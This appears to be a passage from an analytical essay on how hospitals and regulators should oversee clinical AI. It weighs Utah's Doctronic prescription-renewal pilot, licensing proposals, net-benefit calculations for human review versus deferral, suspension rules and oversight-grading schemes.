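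The move to Phase 3 is much larger, because at least 90% of renewals will then have no physician's review. A serious-harm rate of 0.24% would mean 240 cases in every 100,000 renewals. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the pilot would need 30,000 patients without a serious harm. Sampling adds to this evidence slowly. If the software handles 1,000 renewals a month and one a month is seriously wrong, a 10% sample will include such a case about once every ten months. Sampling is better at detecting a sudden failure. If a faulty update made 5% of renewals wrong, the first month's sample of 100 would include about five of them.

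The stages can therefore expose a badly unsafe system, but they can't show that the software is as safe as the doctors who renew prescriptions now. To show that, the state would have to track outcomes for all the patients, for instance through hospital records, and compare them with outcomes for similar patients in usual care. It could also count cases separately for each group of drugs, and require a physician's approval for blood thinners long after dropping that requirement for allergy tablets.

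Changes to the software or the drug list weaken the evidence already collected. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians thought many referrals were overcautious. That would give more patients a quick answer, but the extra approvals would come from cases the software now refers, and earlier approvals provide little evidence about those. The company also hopes to add some injected diabetes drugs, each of which would start with no cases.

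Seven months after launch, Doctronic's pilot was still in Phase 1. Meanwhile, the state has approved others. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four pilots in all, from Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August, and the state's slides mention about 40 more proposals.

### Licensing clinical AI in steps

*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, which Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published in JAMA in April 2026, would turn such stages into a national system. Emanuel and Wachter disagree about how much doctors will add once AI outperforms them, but both want it tested before it works alone. Bergman told Penn LDI that the AI would first have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, and pass any relevant specialist exams. It would then treat a set number of patients under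 supervision, much as new doctors do in residency. After that it would get a licence limited to stated tasks in a stated setting, and would have to renew the licence every year or two. A new federal office would set the standards and monitor the results.

Doctronic's main evidence before launch was a study by its own scientists of 500 urgent-care consultations. The software's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, but the study did not test prescription renewals. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, who proposed a similar licence in 2025, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before launch.

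Exam questions supply the facts needed to answer them, so an examination would screen out software that lacks medical knowledge but would not detect that software lacks a patient's blood results. The supervised period is the more valuable test, but it would have to be long. Ruling out a rate of serious harm above one patient in 1,000 takes 3,000 patients with no such harm, more than twice as many as in Doctronic's first two phases. A rural clinic that sees 15 patients a day would need about 200 working days to reach that number. Pooling results from many clinics would be faster, but it could hide a clinic where the software does badly. Bergman, citing Epic's sepsis alarm, wants each health system to test AI on its own patients.

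## How the cases differ, and how to choose between the options

Utah plans to stop having physicians review most prescription renewals, the Swedish breast-screening trial had a radiologist read every scan, and the American eye-screening software works without a clinician. Each arrangement may suit its case, because the seven cases differ in what causes the errors, who can notice them, and what care patients would get without the AI. The experiments with wrong AI advice appear in the table as drafted messages and notes.

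| Case | Main source of lasting error | Can anyone see it in time? | Can the harm be undone? | Does a human know more? | Usual care | Option used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alarm | Early sepsis resembles other illness | False alarms yes, misses seldom | Often not | Yes, at the bedside | Staff find many cases themselves | Review of alarms |
| Drafted messages and notes | False or outdated statements | Yes, if the doctor checks the source | Usually, until someone acts on them | Yes, if she has seen the patient | Doctors write their own | Review of every draft |
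| Breast screening | Some cancers do not show on X-rays | Only with another test | Partly | Sometimes | Two radiologists, who miss over a quarter of cancers | Deferral to a second reader |
| Eye screening | Photographs miss some disease | Usually at the next screening | Mostly, as the disease is slow | A specialist does, a family doctor does not | Often no examination | Restricted use, with referral if images are poor |
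| Liver offers | Target stops at five years | Only in totals | No | No doctor sees all the patients | Regional centres chose | Score, with separate routes for some patients |
| Pneumonia and coma predictions | Past treatment shapes the records | Not if the patient dies untreated | No | Only about the effect of treatment | Doctors make similar predictions | One pneumonia model not used |
| Prescription renewals | Missing test results | Sometimes only after months | Depends on the drug | Only with records or tests | Quick approval, or a gap in treatment | Review, withdrawn in stages |

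Whether human review can work depends mostly on what the reviewer knows. The doctors who checked discharge summaries had just examined the child, while Utah's reviewing physicians had only the answers the software had collected.

The table also shows that autonomy is a poor measure of danger. The eye-screening software gives its answer without a doctor, but most patients it misses can be found a year later. An algorithm that predicts death after cardiac arrest would be more dangerous even though a doctor would make every decision, because the patient would die before anyone could discover a wrong prediction.

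### Missed cases and false alarms on one scale

To compare the options, a hospital has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, derive this number from the lowest risk at which a patient would want treatment or further tests. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. Among five men at 20% risk, one has cancer and four do not, so he treats one missed cancer as being as bad as four unnecessary biopsies. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 in the blood-test example applied the same weight.

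If the threshold is p, a missed case counts as (1 − p)/p false alarms. *Net benefit* is then

(true alarms − false alarms × p/(1 − p)) ÷ number of patients.

In *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) apply this to 100 men, 25 of whom have aggressive prostate cancer. Doing a biopsy on every man finds all 25 cancers but includes 75 unnecessary biopsies. Using a blood marker to decide who gets a biopsy would reduce the unnecessary biopsies to 50 but miss three cancers. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one cancer considers a missed cancer as bad as nine unnecessary biopsies. At that weight, doing a biopsy on every man has a net benefit of 16.7%, equivalent to finding 16.7 cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. The marker has a net benefit of 16.4%. The marker is better for a doctor with a threshold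 of 20%, who would do at most five biopsies to find one cancer.

Because doctors and patients disagree about the weight, the method plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, insist that researchers choose the range before they see which model performs best. Otherwise a manufacturer could pick the weight that favours its product.

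Some results from the seven cases look different on this scale. In Córdoba, letting software clear low-risk mammograms led to about seven more recalls and one more detected cancer per 1,000 women. The strategy failed the trial's test on recalls, but it has the higher net benefit if a missed cancer is considered worse than about six false recalls and the extra cancers needed treatment.

At Michigan, the sepsis alarm flagged 843 septic patients and raised 6,128 false alarms. If all 843 count as benefits, the alarm is worth having when each outweighs about seven false alarms. If only the 183 who were not already getting timely antibiotics count, each has to outweigh more than 33 false alarms. Net benefit assumes that clinicians act on the output and that acting on it helps, so a hospital should count only the cases in which the software could have changed the treatment.

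### One model, several ways to use it

Suppose a model screens 10,000 patients, 500 of whom are ill. It misses 50 of them and raises 950 false alarms. If one miss does as much harm as 20 false alarms, the model's harm score is 50 × 20 + 950 = 1,950. This weighting implies a risk threshold for acting of just under 5%. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a threshold of exactly 5% makes an untreated disease 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. Ranking the options from lowest to highest harm score gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest net benefit.

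The numbers in the table are invented. The last three columns show the harm score if a miss counts as 5, 20 or 50 false alarms.

| Option | Misses | False alarms | Miss = 5 | Miss = 20 | Miss = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 80 | 700 | 1,100 | 2,300 | 4,700 |
| Model alone | 50 | 950 | 1,200 | 1,950 | 3,450 |
| Review of every output, 2% of right answers spoiled | 44 | 836 | 1,056 | 1,716 | 3,036 |
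| Review of every output, 5% of right answers spoiled | 57.5 | 1,092.5 | 1,380 | 2,243 | 3,968 |
| Deferral of a fifth of patients to better-informed specialists | 30 | 570 | 720 | 1,170 | 2,070 |
| Usual care for one group, model for the rest | 40 | 900 | 1,100 | 1,700 | 2,900 |

In both review rows, the reviewers correct 30% of the model's errors, which removes 15 misses and 285 false alarms. If they also spoil 2% of its right answers, they add 9 misses and 171 false alarms, and the score falls from 1,950 to 1,716. If they instead spoil 5%, the score rises to about 2,243, almost as high as the score for usual care. Review stops helping when reviewers spoil more than 3.3% of the right answers, according to the break-even condition.

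Deferral sends specialists the patients about whom the model is least sure, in line with Chow's rule. These 2,000 patients account for 30 of the model's misses and 570 of its false alarms. If specialists make only 10 misses and 190 false alarms on these patients, the total score falls from 1,950 to 1,170. If they do no better than the model, the score doesn't change and their time is wasted.

The last row shows the effect of restricting the model's use. In one group of patients, the model makes 30 misses and 200 false alarms, while usual care would make 20 and 150. Returning that group to usual care lowers the score to 1,700.

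The ranking depends partly on the weight given to a miss. Usual care makes 30 more misses than the model but 250 fewer false alarms, so it is better than the model if a miss counts as fewer than about eight false alarms. Deferral to better-informed specialists has the lowest score at all three weights, so the hospital could choose it without settling on an exact weight.

These scores leave out clinicians' time. To include the burden of a test, Vickers and colleagues ask how many patients a doctor would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect. If the answer for a review is 500, then 10,000 reviews carry the same burden as 20 missed cases, or 400 points. With that burden included, careful review would score 2,116, worse than the model alone. A specialist's examination may be five times as burdensome as a review, but the hospital needs only 2,000 of them, so deferral also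 carries a burden of 400 points and scores 1,570.

### Questions for a hospital or regulator

The calculation is useful only if the hospital has the right options and can trust its records. It should therefore answer some questions before doing any arithmetic:

1. Would another test or a different target remove the error? If so, change the model first. ISO 14971 likewise puts safer design before other controls.
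2. Could acting on a wrong prediction make it come true? If so, past accuracy is no guide. Use the model only in a randomised trial, or only to give patients extra care.
3. How much harm does usual care do? If the model would do more even with the best available controls, don't use it.
4. Does usual care do better for any recognisable group? If so, keep that group on usual care. If everyone competes for the same scarce treatment, correct the ranking instead.
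5. Does anyone have information that the software lacks, and about which patients? Defer those patients to that person.
6. Would review of the remaining outputs prevent more harm than it causes? Require it only if the hospital's own figures suggest so and the gain justifies the time.
7. If the software is wrong, how soon will someone notice, and can they undo the harm? The later and the less reversible, the more patients the hospital must follow before it removes a human check.

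The first question leads to the missing blood tests and medical records for Utah's renewals, and to the five-year limit for the liver score. The sepsis alarm case reaches the fifth question because a bedside nurse has information the software lacks about every patient, not only the flagged ones.

### When to suspend use

Before launch, the hospital should set the conditions for suspending the software. Otherwise staff will have to decide under pressure whether to suspend it, as Utah's officials would if the Doctronic pilot harmed patients.

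In the example, the model alone becomes worse than usual care if it misses more than 67 of the 500 ill patients, or about 13.5%, assuming the false alarms stay the same. The hospital could therefore check each batch of 100 ill patients and suspend the model if it missed 14 or more. If the true miss rate were still 10%, the hospital would suspend the model by mistake in about one batch in eight. If the rate had doubled to 20%, the hospital would detect the change in the first batch about 95% of the time. To use this rule, the hospital has to follow up patients whom the model did not flag.

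A fault in the arrangements around the model can also justify suspending it. A rule that defers cases to specialists stops protecting patients if the specialists have a backlog of months, as could have happened in Thailand. If one group of patients starts to do worse than it would under usual care, the hospital can stop using the model for that group alone.

Suspension can be partial. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, suggest withholding, downgrading or suspending particular actions when the conditions that support them fail. For example, Doctronic's software could again require a physician to approve each blood-thinner renewal while it continued to renew allergy tablets on its own. But every form of suspension depends on usual care, so a hospital that has laid off its radiologists may have no safe alternative to the AI.

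A single hospital may see too few patients to notice a rare harm. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* proposes a registry where health systems using the same device share summary results, which would help detect such harms. It also proposes that manufacturers periodically rerun some devices on their original test data, less often if the results stay stable. These reruns would reveal changes in the software but not in the patients.

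### Schemes that grade oversight

The United States has no federal regulation of AI agents in health care, and industry groups have been writing their own guidance, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*. Researchers have also proposed schemes that call for more human oversight when the danger is greater.

Kandikatla and Radeljić's *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) bases risk on how strongly the model influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. Seriousness combines the severity of the harm, its probability and the chance of detecting the error before harm occurs. At the highest risk, a human makes the decision and the model only advises. At medium risk, a human approves each output. At low risk, the system works alone while humans monitor it.

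The scheme adds human involvement as the risk rises, whether or not the human would make fewer errors. For retinopathy screening, Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend that a physician review the software's findings to avoid false positives. At the German hospital, such a review would have prevented many false positives but missed more disease, and a family doctor usually can't grade the photographs. Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that review causes delays and that clinicians may be blamed for failures they could not have understood.

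Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, borrow a method from radiation oncology. Staff score each possible failure from 1 to 10 for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. In their example, a hardware failure scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5, while a model that gives unreliable predictions scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240. The hospital then concentrates its safety work on the failures with the highest scores.

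This formula scores detectability more explicitly than net benefit does, and it covers the whole clinical process, including mistakes by staff. But it gives every failure that occurs in more than 5% of cases the maximum frequency score of 10. For the blood-test software, adding the second test would reduce errors from 25% to 9% without changing that score. Mercolli and colleagues allow a hospital to lower the detection score if later checks would stop a faulty output, but the hospital should first measure how many errors those checks catch. Neither this formula nor Kandikatla and Radeljić's includes the harm done by usual care, so neither can show whether patients would be better off without the software.

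*From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) classifies uses of medical AI by traffic-light colours. Patient-education drafts are green and need only standard oversight. Sepsis-type risk alerts and drafted messages to patients are yellow and require human review, local testing and monitoring of subgroups. Autonomous diagnosis and prescribing are red, meaning that hospitals should avoid them without formal evidence and governance. The red zone also includes systems that "transfer liability to clinicians without meaningful control". Few safety schemes class misplaced responsibility as a danger in itself. However, requiring review in the yellow zone has the same weakness as a duty to sign off unless the hospital measures what the review achieves.

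Other schemes grade autonomy. Liu and Liu describe five levels, from A0, where software only supplies information, to A4, where it manages care and adapts over time. At A2 the software prepares an action for a human to authorise, while at A3 it acts within limits without a human authorising each case. Doctronic's renewals would therefore move from A2 to A3 between its first and second phases. The levels apply to particular tasks rather than whole products, which suits a drug list that includes both vitamins and blood thinners. Liu and Liu add that moving to a higher level is optional and A1 or A2 may remain the right one.

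*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) argues for more delegation to AI. Clinical AI now mostly just supports clinicians, who see its output either from the start or after their own first review. It could instead handle some cases alone, as it did with low-risk scans in the Córdoba trial's second strategy. Whether that lowers harm depends on how the software performs on those cases.

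*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* recognises that risk also depends on how invasive and reversible a procedure is, so more autonomy does not always mean more risk. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* grades risk by how severe and how direct the harm could be. It places software that supports clinical decisions in the second-highest of four tiers, below software that intervenes directly or acts when time is critical. An algorithm that advises doctors to stop life support would probably fall into that second-highest tier, although it could do more lasting harm than many systems in the top one.

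Liu and Liu's *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (2026), a proposal for machines that physically handle patients, comes closest to the seventh question in the list. It would first require the machine to be competent, then limit what it may do according to whether staff could detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse or treat the harm, and whether the consequences would stay limited. Under the proposal, hospitals should restrict, redesign or refuse any use that fails these criteria. The criteria also fit software that never touches a patient, and would favour using AI for eye screening and acne creams over using it for decisions about life support. The proposal has not yet been tested empirically.

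### Whether harms to different patients add up

A model can reduce the total number of ill patients missed while leaving some patients worse off, and the lower total does not compensate them. In the worked example, the model misses 50 ill patients and usual care misses 80, a reduction of 30. Usual care would have found anywhere from none to all 50 of the patients the model misses, depending on how far the two sets overlap.

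But nobody knows before the screening who these patients will be. If the model lowers the chance of a miss for every recognisable group, each patient has reason to prefer it, at least if she worries more about misses than about false alarms. This doesn't justify using the model for a group in which it does worse, such as the one with 30 misses instead of 20. Under the fourth question, that group returns to usual care. A sensible rule for a hospital is to add up harms within each group and require that no group do worse than it would without the software.

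This rule may be impossible to satisfy when patients compete for a scarce treatment, such as a donated liver. The harm score can then be used to measure the size of the trade-off, but not to decide who should bear it.

A more radical objection is that no number of false alarms is as bad as one preventable death. A hospital that acted on this would have to flag every patient, because any higher threshold spares some people a false alarm but misses others who are ill. False alarms can also cause serious harm. Vickers and colleagues quote a urologist who puts the infection rate after a prostate biopsy at about 4%. Every threshold implies some weighting of missed cases against false alarms, and that weighting is easier to challenge if the hospital states it.

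### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

In June 2026 the AMA adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool, "not an autonomous decision-maker". According to Bruce (2026), the AMA's October framework for AI agents requires AI to earn clinical authority through evidence. The June principle rules out autonomy however good the software's record is, while the October framework implies that a good enough record could justify it.

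One reason to hold software to a higher standard than doctors is that its mistakes are repeated wherever it is used. A doctor who misreads a sign harms her own patients, and a colleague may notice, but every hospital that used Epic's first sepsis model had the same wrong prediction target. Software also changes with each update, and most of the early evidence about it comes from the company selling it.

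But a higher standard of performance can harm patients. Suppose a regulator allowed the model only if it did at most half as much harm as usual care. The limit would be 1,150, so the model alone would fail at 1,950, and deferral would narrowly fail at 1,170. Patients would stay with usual care, which is the most harmful of the three options at 2,300.

The reasons for caution support a higher standard of evidence instead. If a study tests the model on 100 ill patients and it misses ten, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 5% to 18%. The model becomes worse than usual care at 13.5%, so a regulator should ask for more data. If it misses 50 of 500, the plausible range is about 7.5% to 13%, which is low enough if the figures for usual care and false alarms are right. Doctors never had to produce such evidence about themselves, so this standard is unequal, but it is reasonable for a product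 that could spread to hundreds of hospitals before anyone noticed a fault. Regulators should ask for less when harm is mild and easy to reverse. Ruling out rare harms takes far more patients, by the rule of three.

Comparing software with local usual care could have the uncomfortable effect of leaving poorer areas with software that richer ones reject. A hospital whose doctors miss only 50 patients and raise 700 false alarms has a score of 1,700 and should not use the model alone, while a clinic with no specialist might gain a great deal from it. Refusing the clinic the software would not give its patients a specialist, but a government could treat the software as a stopgap and keep training specialists.

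### Working without all the numbers

*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast radiotherapy, holds that the value of a correct finding and the harm of a false alarm are unknown in most applications and "impossible to measure". Vickers and colleagues reply that an exact weight is unnecessary. Their urologist would not do a biopsy below a 5% risk of serious cancer and can't imagine many patients refusing one above 20%. Those limits imply that missing a serious cancer is as bad as 4 to 19 unnecessary biopsies. If one option is best throughout that range, doctors can choose it without agreeing on an exact weight. Doctors who can't give any range also can't say what to do when the model estimates a 40% risk.

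This is a good answer about weights, but other numbers are harder to get. Hardly any hospital knows how many errors its reviewers correct, how many correct answers they change to wrong ones, or how often its doctors make mistakes without the software. *When impact trials are not feasible* presents decision curves as a way to estimate a model's possible impact without a trial. Unlike a trial, such an estimate doesn't capture what staff do with the model's decisions.

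A hospital can collect some of these numbers before it commits to an option, by running the model without showing anyone the output and by having reviewers record their own answers before they see the model's. For deferral, it only needs to know whether specialists do better than the model on the deferred patients, and a sample of those patients may be enough to find out.

Until then, the break-even values show which missing number matters most. In the example, assuming reviewers correct 30% of wrong answers, the hospital needs to know only whether they spoil more or less than 3.3% of right ones, not their exact error rate. If the hospital can't find out, deferral may be safer because it leaves most right answers untouched.

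Vickers and colleagues argue that the option with the best expected result is the rational choice even if its advantage is not statistically significant. They compare this to choosing between two bus routes, where anyone in a hurry should take the one that has been faster on average. The argument holds if the estimates are unbiased. Epic's first sepsis model performed worse in Michigan than Epic had reported, so a hospital should be cautious about applying the argument to a manufacturer's own figures.

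More data may not help when predictions lead doctors to withhold treatment, because net benefit calculated from a hospital's records would count every self-fulfilling prediction of death in the test's favour.
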